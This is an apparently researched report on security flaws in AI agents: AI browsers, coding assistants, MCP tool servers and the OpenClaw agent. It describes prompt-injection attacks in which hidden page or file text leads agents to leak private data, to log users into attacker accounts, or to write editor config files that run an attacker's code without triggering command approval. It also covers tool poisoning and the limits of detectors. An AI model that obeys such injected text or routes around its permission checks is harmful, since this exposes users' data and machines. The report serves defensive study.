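Trail of Bits demonstrated each of these stages. The auditors made an agent repeat a false account of the first Moon landing, then leak chat content, and then data from a site where the user was logged in. In another test, they combined an injection with a reverse flow, and the agent silently logged the user in to an account that the attacker controlled. A user who didn't notice might then type private information into it. Restricting the agent to approved sites did not reliably stop the leaks, because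 an attacker can sometimes observe requests to a legitimate site.

The auditors compare these problems with two older web flaws. In cross-site scripting, a site displays a stranger's text without disabling any code in it, and the browser runs that code with the site's authority. In cross-site request forgery, one site makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in, which treats the request as the user's own. Prompt injection resembles cross-site scripting because both turn data into instructions, while an agent that uses the user's logins on a stranger's orders resembles cross-site request forgery.

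Developers prevent cross-site scripting largely by stripping code out of text that strangers submit. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that an injected instruction passes through such a filter because it is plain text with no code in it. Keeping sites isolated from one another is the part of the defence that still applies.

### Which requests an extended policy would allow

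For this reason Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered a chat. If the list is empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent could send none, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model's output. Each attached file would count as a separate origin.

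Suppose a user starts a new chat and asks for a summary of the recipe page. The list is empty, so the agent may fetch the page, and the blog goes on the list. The agent may then fetch a second page from the same blog. If hidden text in a comment tells it to open the user's email, the browser blocks the request because the email site has a different origin, even if the agent doesn't recognise the comment as an attack.

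The browser would also refuse if the user asked the agent to email the recipe to a friend. If the user attached a meal plan as a PDF, the agent could no longer send a request even to the blog. The agent could search the web only before it had read anything, because search results mix many sources.

The approach seems less flexible than Trail of Bits claims. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post from Google's Chrome security team, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The proposed rule forbids this. It also doesn't prevent theft within one site. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a stranger's Instagram message led an agent to leak details of the user's contacts or messages. One possible route for the leak was Instagram's own chat, which has the same origin.

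Trail of Bits also proposes a stricter alternative, giving the agent a separate browser without the user's logins. This removes most of what an attacker could steal, but it also makes the agent much less convenient because it can't use the user's accounts.

Google's design for Chrome is meant to let the agent work across sites. Parker describes two lists for each task, one of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. A separate component that never receives web page text decides which origins are relevant. The recipe blog and the supermarket could both be on the lists while the user's email stayed off them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance, or how well that judgement resists malicious input. Google's first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act, which may explain why Gemini still read other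 sites' frames in the February tests.

Pages often load scripts from other companies, and browsers can treat whatever those scripts write into the page as the page's own content. This is a problem for any scheme based on origins. Iqbal examined 1,270 real pages and found that browsers attribute 58.7% of such outside elements to the site itself. Chrome's design hides unrelated frames, but the model can still see this material. Iqbal's alternative records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner, and those attacks could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The system disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

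### What the June 2026 tests added

Wang and colleagues supplied the attack figures that the Washington study lacked. In their main tests, the user had the agent handle private information on one page and then moved to a second page containing injected text. A trial counted as a leak only if exactly the targeted data appeared on the second page. For each closed browser and model, they ran three trials on each of 50 pairings of page types. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 trials for Atlas, 92 in 150 for Comet with a model from Anthropic, and 100 in 150 for Comet with one from Google.

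The websites were imitations, and three trials per pairing are too few to compare types of page, but the totals are far too high to be due to chance. In these trials, researchers also demonstrated a leak between sites in Comet, which had previously only been shown to meet the conditions, although the data travelled through the agent's history and not through a frame.

In tests without an attacker, the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, copied a framed site's data into the outer page in every trial. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent instead visited the two sites one after the other.

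Wang and colleagues then built SOPGuard, a fix for BrowserOS. It labels each piece of data with the origin it came from. If the agent summarises or calculates something from that data, the result inherits the labels. Before the agent types text into a page, the browser compares the labels with the page's origin, and if they differ, it pauses and asks the user. In the recipe example, the user could approve sending the ingredients to the supermarket, which Trail of Bits' rule would block.

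SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in the benchmark to zero and lengthened tasks by 2% to 6%. The researchers found no measurable loss of usefulness on four sets of tasks. But on three of those sets, the agent completed only about 16% to 53% of the work even without SOPGuard, so a small loss could be hard to detect.

The zero doesn't include transfers that the user approves, because the researchers don't define those as violations, so the protection depends on people reading the warning. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which users did not reliably notice warnings and grew tired of repeated prompts. SOPGuard also relies on the agent's own model to work out where derived data came from, and attackers can try to mislead that model with injected text. Such attacks succeeded slightly more often than the originals but took many more attempts, and the researchers accept that stronger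 ones may exist. A weaker model also made more labelling mistakes. The benchmark counts data typed into a page, whereas many of Trail of Bits' demonstrations sent data out in web requests.

Detecting the injected text instead did not look promising. Wang and colleagues tried five detectors, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. BrowseSafe, the classifier that Perplexity released, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the type of site.

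### The vendors' answers and the browsers since

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses, and OpenAI declined the report. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the researchers finished the paper. The later University of Washington release lists Perplexity among those that declined. The researchers' question-and-answer page lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied, and the first mention is probably a mistake for Perplexity.

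The study shows little sign of favouring Microsoft, though gifts from the company helped fund it and Microsoft's Edge was in the safer group. The researchers published their test pages so that others can repeat the work, and they reported that only Edge's agent read tabs from several sites without asking.

Atlas, the browser attacked in the study, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date it would stop working and directed users to a ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. This doesn't settle the problem, because the desktop app is meant to handle multiple tabs and account logins, whereas Atlas's Agent Mode could not read other tabs in February. By the study's reasoning, the new product has more to protect. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, describes another OpenAI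 browser, designed to use sites that require a login without revealing the user's credentials to the model. That would protect the password but might not protect the private pages behind the login.

Google has kept to its design. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome was limiting agents to origins relevant to the task, but did not say whether the separate list of readable origins was in use. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach its agent's security boundaries.

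Edge's place in the safer group in the February results may also be out of date. Callahan reported on the news site Forkast that Zenity demonstrated attacks in August on Copilot in Edge, as well as on Claude, Gemini, Comet and Atlas, and that some vendors declined to issue a patch. The account is brief and second-hand, and Zenity sells protection for agents.

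## Coding assistants: more than 30 flaws reported by one researcher

Programmers commonly write code in an integrated development environment (IDE), an editor that also checks and runs the code. As with browsers, vendors have added agents to many IDEs, and these agents can read and change a project's files. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published a study of such products under the name "IDEsaster". The Hacker News reported that he had found more than 30 vulnerabilities in six months, that 24 of them had CVE numbers, and that his attacks worked on every product he tested.

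### The products and the meaning of "affected"

Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists ten products: GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Some are complete editors, some are assistants that work inside an editor, and Claude Code runs from the command line but can connect to an editor. Marzouk apparently chose them for their popularity. Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, a podcast episode in which he discussed the study, describes them as some of the most widely used AI coding tools. The results therefore matter to many programmers but don't come from a random sample of coding assistants.

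Marzouk tested by hand and reached the same outcome through different tools in different products, whereas the study of seven browsers gave every agent the same pages. His method is better for finding flaws, since the tester can adapt to each product, but worse for ranking products, because a determined tester may get into all of them and learn little about which was hardest.

An attack succeeded when outside text steered the model, the agent acted on it without asking the user, and an ordinary editor feature turned that action into harm. The attack could leak private data or run the attacker's program. A product counted as affected in either case, though running the attacker's program is usually much worse.

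The study largely assumes a successful prompt injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), the entry for one of the Cursor flaws in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an agent that turns malicious "after a prompt injection attack already succeeded". This assumption is reasonable for testing the rest of a product, given how well revised injections worked in Perplexity's own tests. But "affected" then describes what an agent could do once an attacker has steered it, without showing how easily an attacker could do so.

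Marzouk works at Microsoft, according to Resilient Cyber. Microsoft owns GitHub and makes the editor Visual Studio Code, so several of the tested products compete with its own. The results don't obviously favour Microsoft, since Copilot appears in all three groups of attacks that The Hacker News describes.

### How old editor features became dangerous

Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks the agent to explain it, and the agent follows instructions hidden in one of the files. If the agent needs the developer's permission to run commands but can edit the project's files freely, the developer might expect some damaged files at worst.

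However, an editor reacts to the files it has open. Some data files can give a web address for a description of their format, and the editor contacts that address automatically. An agent that writes such a file can make the editor send a request to a stranger's server, possibly with private data in it. Other files tell the editor which program to use for a routine job, such as checking code for errors. An agent that changes one of these can make the editor start a program that an attacker chose. In both cases the agent only edits a file, which doesn't trigger its permission check for commands or web requests.

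These features were fairly safe while a person made every change, because developers have little reason to attack themselves. Marzouk told The Hacker News that vendors of AI editors leave the underlying editor out of their threat models: "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years."

Asking the developer to approve each edit did not always protect the data. Tom's Hardware reports that the web request went out even when the editor previewed the change first, so approval could come too late. Marzouk argued on the podcast that developers who face hundreds of approvals get tired and switch them off.

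### What was new in the study

The Hacker News distinguishes Marzouk's class of attacks from earlier ones on coding agents, which combined prompt injection with a faulty tool or made the agent change its own configuration. In the new class, the agent's tools and the editor's features can all work as designed, and the flaw comes from combining them.

Some of the records are hard to classify as old or new kinds of flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58335* (2025), the entry for JetBrains' coding assistant Junie, attributes the leak to the assistant's search function. The Hacker News calls that function a vulnerable tool, which makes it an older kind of flaw. The function gave the agent access to a sensitive file, and the editor then sent the contents out in an automatic web request. JetBrains could have fixed either the search function or the automatic request.

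The Hacker News identifies ten of the 24 CVE records by number as belonging to the new class, so the headline total is a poor measure of how much was new. The article also covers flaws that other people found at about the same time, which are not part of Marzouk's total. These include one in OpenAI's Codex CLI and several in Google's Antigravity editor. The Codex flaw was of a familiar type, in which the program ran commands from its configuration at start-up without the user's approval.

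### Three editor features, ten CVE records

The ten records come from only three features.

| What the agent could change | Outcome | Products with a CVE record | Products without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data files that make the editor contact a web address | Private data leaks | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie | GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
| Editor settings | An attacker's code runs | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed | Claude Code |
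| Workspace configuration, which can override settings | An attacker's code runs | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code | None listed |

Many coding assistants build on an existing editor, and Resilient Cyber describes this shared layer as the source of the whole class of flaws. The makers still received separate CVE numbers. This fits the CVE Program's rule because the editor's feature was not itself faulty and each maker decided separately to let an agent write the files that control it.

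A reader could fairly count three flaws, ten records or fourteen combinations of product and feature in this table. Cursor and Roo Code have three records each. Copilot has two because nobody assigned a number to its data leak, which the others also had, so the lower count does not mean Copilot is safer.

Copilot's two records are also related. Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces a post in which Marzouk announced that he had bypassed the fix for CVE-2025-53773, an earlier Copilot flaw that someone else had reported. Microsoft gave the bypass its own CVE number, so the incomplete fix raised Copilot's count from one to two.

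### Why 100% does not mean equal risk

Although all ten products tested were affected, the evidence for the data leak is closer to three independent observations than to ten. Tom's Hardware reports that the leak appeared in Visual Studio Code, JetBrains' editors and Zed, and an assistant that runs on one of these is likely to share that editor's behaviour. The results are strong evidence that editor makers had overlooked the problem, but they are weak evidence about any assistant that works in some other way.

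The flaws also varied in severity. INCIBE rates the Cursor leak 5.9 (medium). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) lists a score of 8.0 (high) for Copilot's second flaw, which let an attacker run code. Databases also score the same flaw differently. Intruder's copy of the Copilot record has 5.7 and describes the outcome as bypassing a security feature. INCIBE gives the Junie flaw 5.5, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-58335* (2025) gives it 7.5 (high). Tenable also lists an EPSS value of about 0.4% for the Junie flaw, which is the estimated chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days.

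Both routes to running code also depended on the user's settings, because the agent had to be able to write files without asking. The Hacker News notes that products allowed this by default for files inside the project, so this requirement protected only users who had chosen a stricter setting. An attack could do much less damage if the assistant ran inside a container, isolated from the rest of the machine. Marzouk considers such isolation the most important defence.

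### Patches, an advisory and a warning

Vendors had been fixing these flaws for months before the study appeared. Cursor's record dates from June 2025, when version 0.51.0 turned off the automatic download of format descriptions. That stopped the leak but removed a feature people used. In *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, a request on Cursor's user forum, a programmer complained about having to choose between helpful editing features and closing "a gaping hole to malicious agents". Visual Studio Code already had a less drastic fix, a list of trusted addresses, but Cursor had not yet adopted it. A user who turned the feature back on would be exposed again, even in a version that the record lists as fixed.

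Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) announced a confirmation step before agents edit sensitive files. Microsoft fixed Copilot's second flaw in version 1.106.2 that November. A list of sensitive files helps only if it includes every file that can make the editor do something risky, which is hard to ensure because editors have so many features. According to Tom's Hardware, Marzouk concluded that vendors cannot eliminate this class of flaw in the short term and will eventually have to redesign what agents may do inside a project. The Copilot bypass supports his conclusion, but one bypass is limited evidence for so broad a claim.

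Amazon Web Services (AWS) published an advisory covering Kiro in October 2025, without CVE numbers. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), since 1 August Kiro has asked for confirmation before the risky actions in Supervised mode. The flaw had also affected Autopilot mode, but the advisory mentions no confirmation there. It also lists version 0.1.42 as both affected and repaired, presumably by mistake. AWS thanked Marzouk and two other research teams, so adding up different researchers' published totals would probably count some flaws twice.

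Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* objects to the lack of a CVE number for a flaw in that assistant, which had the same impact as a Copilot flaw that Microsoft had numbered. AWS did assign CVE numbers to later flaws in Kiro, its other coding assistant, including one from January 2026 (AWS's *CVE-2026-0830*, 2026) and another from March (AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE*, 2026). Both could let an attacker run code when a user opened a malicious project. Part of the rise in Kiro's CVE count between 2025 and 2026 therefore comes from AWS's record-keeping rather than a decline in Kiro's security.

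Anthropic responded to the findings in Claude Code with a security warning, and its documentation for JetBrains editors still carried one in December 2026. The warning says that Claude Code, in a mode that accepts edits automatically, may be able to change files that the editor then runs, which could bypass the permission prompts for commands. It advises users to approve edits by hand and use only trusted prompts.

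This answer has some merit, because the user chooses the mode and Anthropic now excludes some protected locations from automatic approval. But the warning protects only people who read it and act on it, and Marzouk's point about tired developers applies to them too. A company that checks its software against the CVE catalogue would not find the problem.

### Coding agents at Black Hat in August 2026

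Eight months later, Elad Meged of the security firm Novee presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference. The research covered agents that run unattended, which software projects often use to answer bug reports or review proposed changes. On a public project, anyone can submit text for the agent to read, and the automated job may have access to passwords and other secrets.

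Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged tested each vendor's agent on the vendor's own project with the default settings. The vendors therefore could not blame a careless customer. In each product, one part marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark to take a more powerful action than the original check covered.

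Meged found three such flaws in Claude Code's automated version, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first let an outsider run code. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command shell, he could still extract secrets, first through commands that needed no approval and then through an approved website. Anthropic fixed the website flaw in version 2.1.163. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official CVE record, scores it 6.0 (medium) and includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) scores it 6.5 under an older version of the scoring system and notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix. sec-certs' *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) labels it critical.

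Google gave a flaw in Gemini CLI the maximum severity score of 10.0. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the advisory of 24 April, which says that an outsider's files could make the agent run commands on the host machine before its sandbox had started. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw had no CVE number at the time, so a search of the CVE catalogue would have missed it. Google said that the flaw affected only non-interactive use, where the tool had automatically trusted the folder it was working in, so the score does not describe the risk to a programmer using Gemini CLI interactively. Google redesigned how the agent decides what to trust.

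In Codex, text that an outsider had influenced in one stage of a job gained the authority of a later, more privileged stage. OpenAI separated the stages so they no longer share files. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, but gives no severity score for the Codex flaw. The headline of Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, calls the flaws in all three vendors' agents critical, which matches Google's score but not the official score for Claude Code's website flaw.

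The flaws Marzouk reported recurred largely because the products shared an editor. Those Meged reported appeared in separate products from three companies, and replacing a shared component would not have fixed them. This suggests that flaws can also recur because developers make the same assumption.

Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes another Black Hat talk on flaws in shared components. Over a year, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point found eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks, the ready-made code that developers use to build agents, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's ADK. These flaws affect the count in the opposite way to IDEsaster's, because one record for a framework's faulty code can stand for many affected products.

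The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan showed how outsiders could steal secrets through Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so users of older versions had no public notice that they needed to update.

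## Automated scans of the servers that give agents their tools

An MCP server is another component that many agents share. Before Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024, each framework for building agents had its own format for tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who wanted three agents to take payments and might have had to write the same payment tool three times. A developer can now write one server that any agent following the protocol can use.

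When an agent connects to a server, the server lists its tools, with each one's name, description and accepted inputs. When the model calls a tool, the agent's software sends the inputs to the server, which runs the tool, for example to open a file or issue a refund. A server on the user's machine usually has the same access as the user's account.

If the server doesn't check those inputs, every agent that uses it has the flaw, however careful the agent's own maker was. One fix is enough when the server's maker hosts it for everyone, but when people run their own copies, each of them has to update, and sometimes no update exists. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents were installing discontinued servers that appeared in their training data, and that these servers had high-severity flaws nobody was fixing.

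There are too many servers for anyone to test by hand, so researchers scan them automatically. *ToFu* (2026), an academic paper by Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, presents a scanner of the same name and reports 253 verified vulnerabilities affecting 343 tools across 118 MCP servers. Divya (2026) reported these figures in October in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*.

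### How the researchers arrived at 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues started with an existing dataset of 13,875 records. They kept GitHub projects with at least ten stars, left out archived projects, and merged repeated listings (one project appeared 35 times). That left 2,222 projects, of which 1,847 were in Python or JavaScript. They could identify tools in 1,404 of these.

The researchers then tried to run the servers, and most did not work. They installed 482, made a tool call on 417, and got a successful result from 273. The rest crashed, or needed passwords and outside services that they did not have. The 118 servers with a verified flaw are therefore 43% of those that ran properly.

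Most of the 273 servers work without an account. Programs that handle local files are therefore probably overrepresented compared with programs that connect to a company's service, so flaws in file handling may be more common among these servers than among MCP servers in general.

The rule for the last step is also a little unclear. The researchers describe it in one place as one successful call and in another as one success "on an adversarial input". Under the second rule, a server that correctly refused every hostile input could be excluded from the total, which would make the share of flawed servers too high. The share is 28% when all 417 servers are counted.

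The share of tools with flaws depends on which tools are counted. The 273 servers contain 3,405 tools, but a single run of the scanner executed only about 1,500. The 343 flawed tools are 10% of all the tools and roughly 23% of those the scanner could execute.

### From 508 candidates to 253 flaws

ToFu uses fuzzing, which means running software many times with varied inputs and watching for failures. Ordinary fuzzers look mostly for crashes, but a tool that opens a file outside its permitted folder may not crash, so the researchers used the tool's own description to define failure. If a tool is described as accessing only files in the user's workspace, it should refuse a request for any other file.

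A language model reads each tool's description and picks the relevant checks from a list of 74, about three on average. It also writes the first test inputs, which the fuzzer then varies for 60 seconds. On Python servers, ToFu can detect which files the tool opens and which addresses it contacts, but on JavaScript servers it mostly relies on whether the tool accepted an input it should have rejected. The language model does not judge the results.

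The scan flagged 508 candidates on 147 servers. For 326 of them, ToFu had observed a dangerous operation or found hostile text unaltered in the tool's output. For the other 182, the only evidence was that the tool had reported success.

The researchers then reviewed the candidates by hand. They reproduced the flaws, read the code and considered each server's purpose, so that a tool for running scripts did not count as flawed just because it ran one. They rejected 103 candidates, about 20%, as false positives and removed another 152 as duplicates. For instance, ten candidates in one media-processing server were all the same flaw. There are more affected tools than flaws because several tools can share faulty code.

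"Verified" therefore means the researchers made a tool behave in a way they judged to be wrong. Like Marzouk, they assumed an attacker can steer the model, and they sent hostile inputs straight to the tools. In a separate test, they passed attacker-supplied inputs through a model to a tool in six agent frameworks. But they did not show that each flaw can be exploited in a real agent with its own filters and permission prompts, or that the servers' maintainers agreed with their judgements.

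The 253 flaws also differ a great deal in seriousness.

| Type of flaw | Number | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Hostile markup comes back unaltered, which matters mainly if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reads or writes files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An attacker adds false lines to a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The server contacts an address of the attacker's choice, possibly on a private network |
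| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool reads a sensitive file and sends its contents out |
| Command injection | 3 | An attacker's command runs on the server |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to clean up after itself |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the 253 vulnerabilities. Both are real weaknesses, but readers who see that number in a headline will probably imagine flaws more like the three command injections.

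Ananto and colleagues do not say how many of the flaws they reported to maintainers or how many have been fixed. The one report they mention concerns a missing check in LangGraph, one of the six frameworks. Users therefore can't tell from the study which of the 118 servers are safe now, and public records would not help much. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched the National Vulnerability Database in February 2026, along with the advisories and issue reports of 100 GitHub projects. They found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers, about a fifth as many as Ananto and colleagues' scan produced.

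### Missed flaws and false alarms

A false negative is a real flaw that a scan misses. ToFu found 231 of its 253 flaws within the standard 60 seconds per tool. It found the other 22 only in longer runs, some of them more than an hour into testing a tool. The researchers did these longer runs on only 34 servers, and would probably have found more flaws by doing them on the other 239.

Scan results also vary by chance. Three identical runs produced similar totals of 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three. As with Brave's retests of Comet, a second scan can miss a flaw that no one has fixed.

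A clean result can also mean that the scanner barely tested the server. ToFu executed all 123 tools of a server for Sitecore, a website-management product, but 122 never succeeded, mostly because they failed at login. That server is among the 155 without a verified flaw.

Running more checks can reduce false negatives, but it increases false positives. When ToFu ran all 74 checks on every tool, it found 13 real flaws that it had missed before. However, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false.

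Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, measured the same trade-off in a different kind of scanner. Their SCAN-MCP analyses a server's code without running it, so a missing password doesn't stop the scan. On a sample of 100 servers it produced 150 reports, and the researchers reproduced 124 of the flaws by hand. They then switched off the scanner's filters and got 519 reports, of which they confirmed 168. The filters had removed 325 reports that nobody could confirm, at the cost of 44 real flaws. (Some unconfirmed reports may also be correct, because the researchers could not always set up the services needed to check them.)

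SCAN-MCP can also find flaws that ToFu would tend to miss, because ToFu tests one tool at a time. One tool may block dangerous requests while another on the same server provides a way around the block. The researchers confirmed 19 of 20 reports of such flaws, and the last tool did not cause the harm alone in any of the 19.

The full scan covered 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports. If the sample's confirmation rate of 83% held for the full scan, about 22,400 of the reports would be correct. But the full scan produced 2.7 reports per server and the sample only 1.5, so the sample may not represent it well. Zha and colleagues also say they do not know how many separate defects the reports describe.

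Using a second AI to check the first doesn't remove the need for this manual work. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 open-source servers, and a second agent kept just over 15,000 of them. In a sample of 2,287, only 438 were still flagged after further checks, and manual review had not yet begun. Trend Micro sells security products, but these figures don't make automated scanning look good.

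### Six scanners, one set of servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other scanners on the same 273 servers.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Tools that break the promises in their descriptions | 118 (43%) | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anything a language model judges unsafe when it reviews the tool | 119 (44%) | 71 |
| CodeQL | Known patterns of insecure code | 95 (35%) | 56 |
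| ToolFuzz | Errors when an agent uses the tool | 92 (34%) | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, first stage | Outside data that can reach a dangerous operation | 48 (18%) | 36 |
| VIPER-MCP, second stage | Flaws from the first stage that an agent managed to exploit | 11 (4%) | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, or code that doesn't match them | 46 (17%) | 23 |

Between them, the other five scanners flagged 198 servers, or 73%. A writer could therefore honestly put the share of flawed servers in the same sample anywhere from 4% to 73%. ToFu and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged almost the same number of servers, but there were only 71 that both flagged, so similar totals don't show that two scanners flagged the same ones.

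The scanners disagree partly because they define a flaw differently. VIPER-MCP confirmed an exploit in a tool for running scripts because the tool ran a harmful one. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running scripts is the tool's purpose. ToFu's rule seems better for judging the tool's code, but a user who connects such a tool to an agent that reads strangers' web pages is still at risk.

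A scanner's results also depend on its settings. Ananto and colleagues used all three parts of Cisco's scanner, which flagged 46 servers, 29 of them solely because of rules that match words in tool descriptions. Zha and colleagues used only the part that compares a tool's code with its description. It produced two reports on their 100 servers, and both were wrong.

### The 2025 survey and the shares since

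Hasan and colleagues conducted the first large study of MCP servers, evaluating 1,899 of them. They found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning, in which a tool's description carries harmful instructions for the model, in 5.5%. They kept both figures when they revised the paper in April 2026, but the data date from March 2025.

The security scans covered far fewer than 1,899 servers. The researchers dropped projects with fewer than ten stars, which left 583. They analysed these with SonarQube, a general code checker, so the 7.2% figure represents 42 servers. The scanner for tool poisoning, mcp-scan, needed a laborious setup for each server, so they ran it on a random sample of 83. No whole number out of 83 comes to 5.5%, which suggests that the scan did not work on all of them. The 5.5% figure represents perhaps four or five servers, so few that the true share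 could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

It could also be higher, because mcp-scan misses a lot. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), it detected only 4 of 120 malicious servers that researchers had built as a test.

We can't tell from the survey's 7.2% and ToFu's 43% whether MCP servers got better or worse, even though the second figure is six times the first and came about a year and a half later. The two studies counted different things. The survey used SonarQube, which compares code with general rules, whereas ToFu ran the tools and counted every case in which they did not behave as promised, including the reflected output that makes up nearly half of its flaws. Both studies covered open-source projects with at least ten stars, but ToFu's sample left out every server that would not run.

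Results from other studies differ even more. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners flag 96.89% of servers as risky, a result the researchers consider unreliable. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) contrasts that figure with results from his own scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) examined live servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Of the 414 in the full audit, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access, though some of these may check users by another method.

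| Study | Servers behind the figure | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 open-source projects with ten or more stars | A match with SonarQube's vulnerability rules | 7.2% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 projects with ten or more stars that ran without an account | A flaw the researchers reproduced and reviewed | 43% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers on the open internet | No OAuth | 91.8% |
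| Chen, An and colleagues | A collection of 64,611 servers | A warning from existing scanners | 96.89% |

Even requiring ten stars can change a result considerably. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. A scan of popular projects comes closer to showing what people use than a scan of everything published. To find out whether the servers are becoming safer, researchers would have to run the same scanner with the same settings on samples chosen in the same way, and check the reports by hand each time.

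## OpenClaw: hundreds of advisories for one agent

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers and control through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar services. It can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages in the user's name. Ananto and colleagues' scan of MCP servers found about two flaws per affected server, but OpenClaw received 470 advisories in eleven weeks. Published totals for OpenClaw range from about 100 to almost 700, depending on who counted, when, and what they included.

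### From weekend project to most-starred software

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, as a weekend project in November 2025. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and it became OpenClaw two days later (Li, Shu and colleagues, *ASTELD*, 2026). Within four days it gained more than 60,000 stars on GitHub, which work like public bookmarks. On 3 March it overtook React, a toolkit for building websites, as GitHub's most-starred software project. By late April it had more than 360,000 stars and 1,800 contributors.

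The project's star count helps explain why so many security researchers looked at it, though stars don't measure how many people run a program. Li and colleagues note that when the project opened to outside contributors, it had no security response team. It also required no code review for skills, the add-ons people share on its marketplace, ClawHub.

### What the 470 advisories describe

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University examined every advisory filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 came in March and the first half of April.

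When someone sends OpenClaw a message, a channel adapter, such as the one for Telegram, receives it and checks whether the sender is on an approved list. The gateway then passes the message to the part that runs the model. If the model calls for a command, the gateway sends the command to a process on the user's machine, which checks it against a policy and runs it, either directly or inside an isolated container.

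| Component | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks who is connecting and passes messages between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Receive messages from outside services and check the sender | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | Carry out actions such as browsing and editing files | 69 | 14.7% |
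| Container | Isolates commands from the rest of the machine | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities that other people wrote | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | Connect the agent to the operating system, the model provider and other agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical advisories and 47 high ones.

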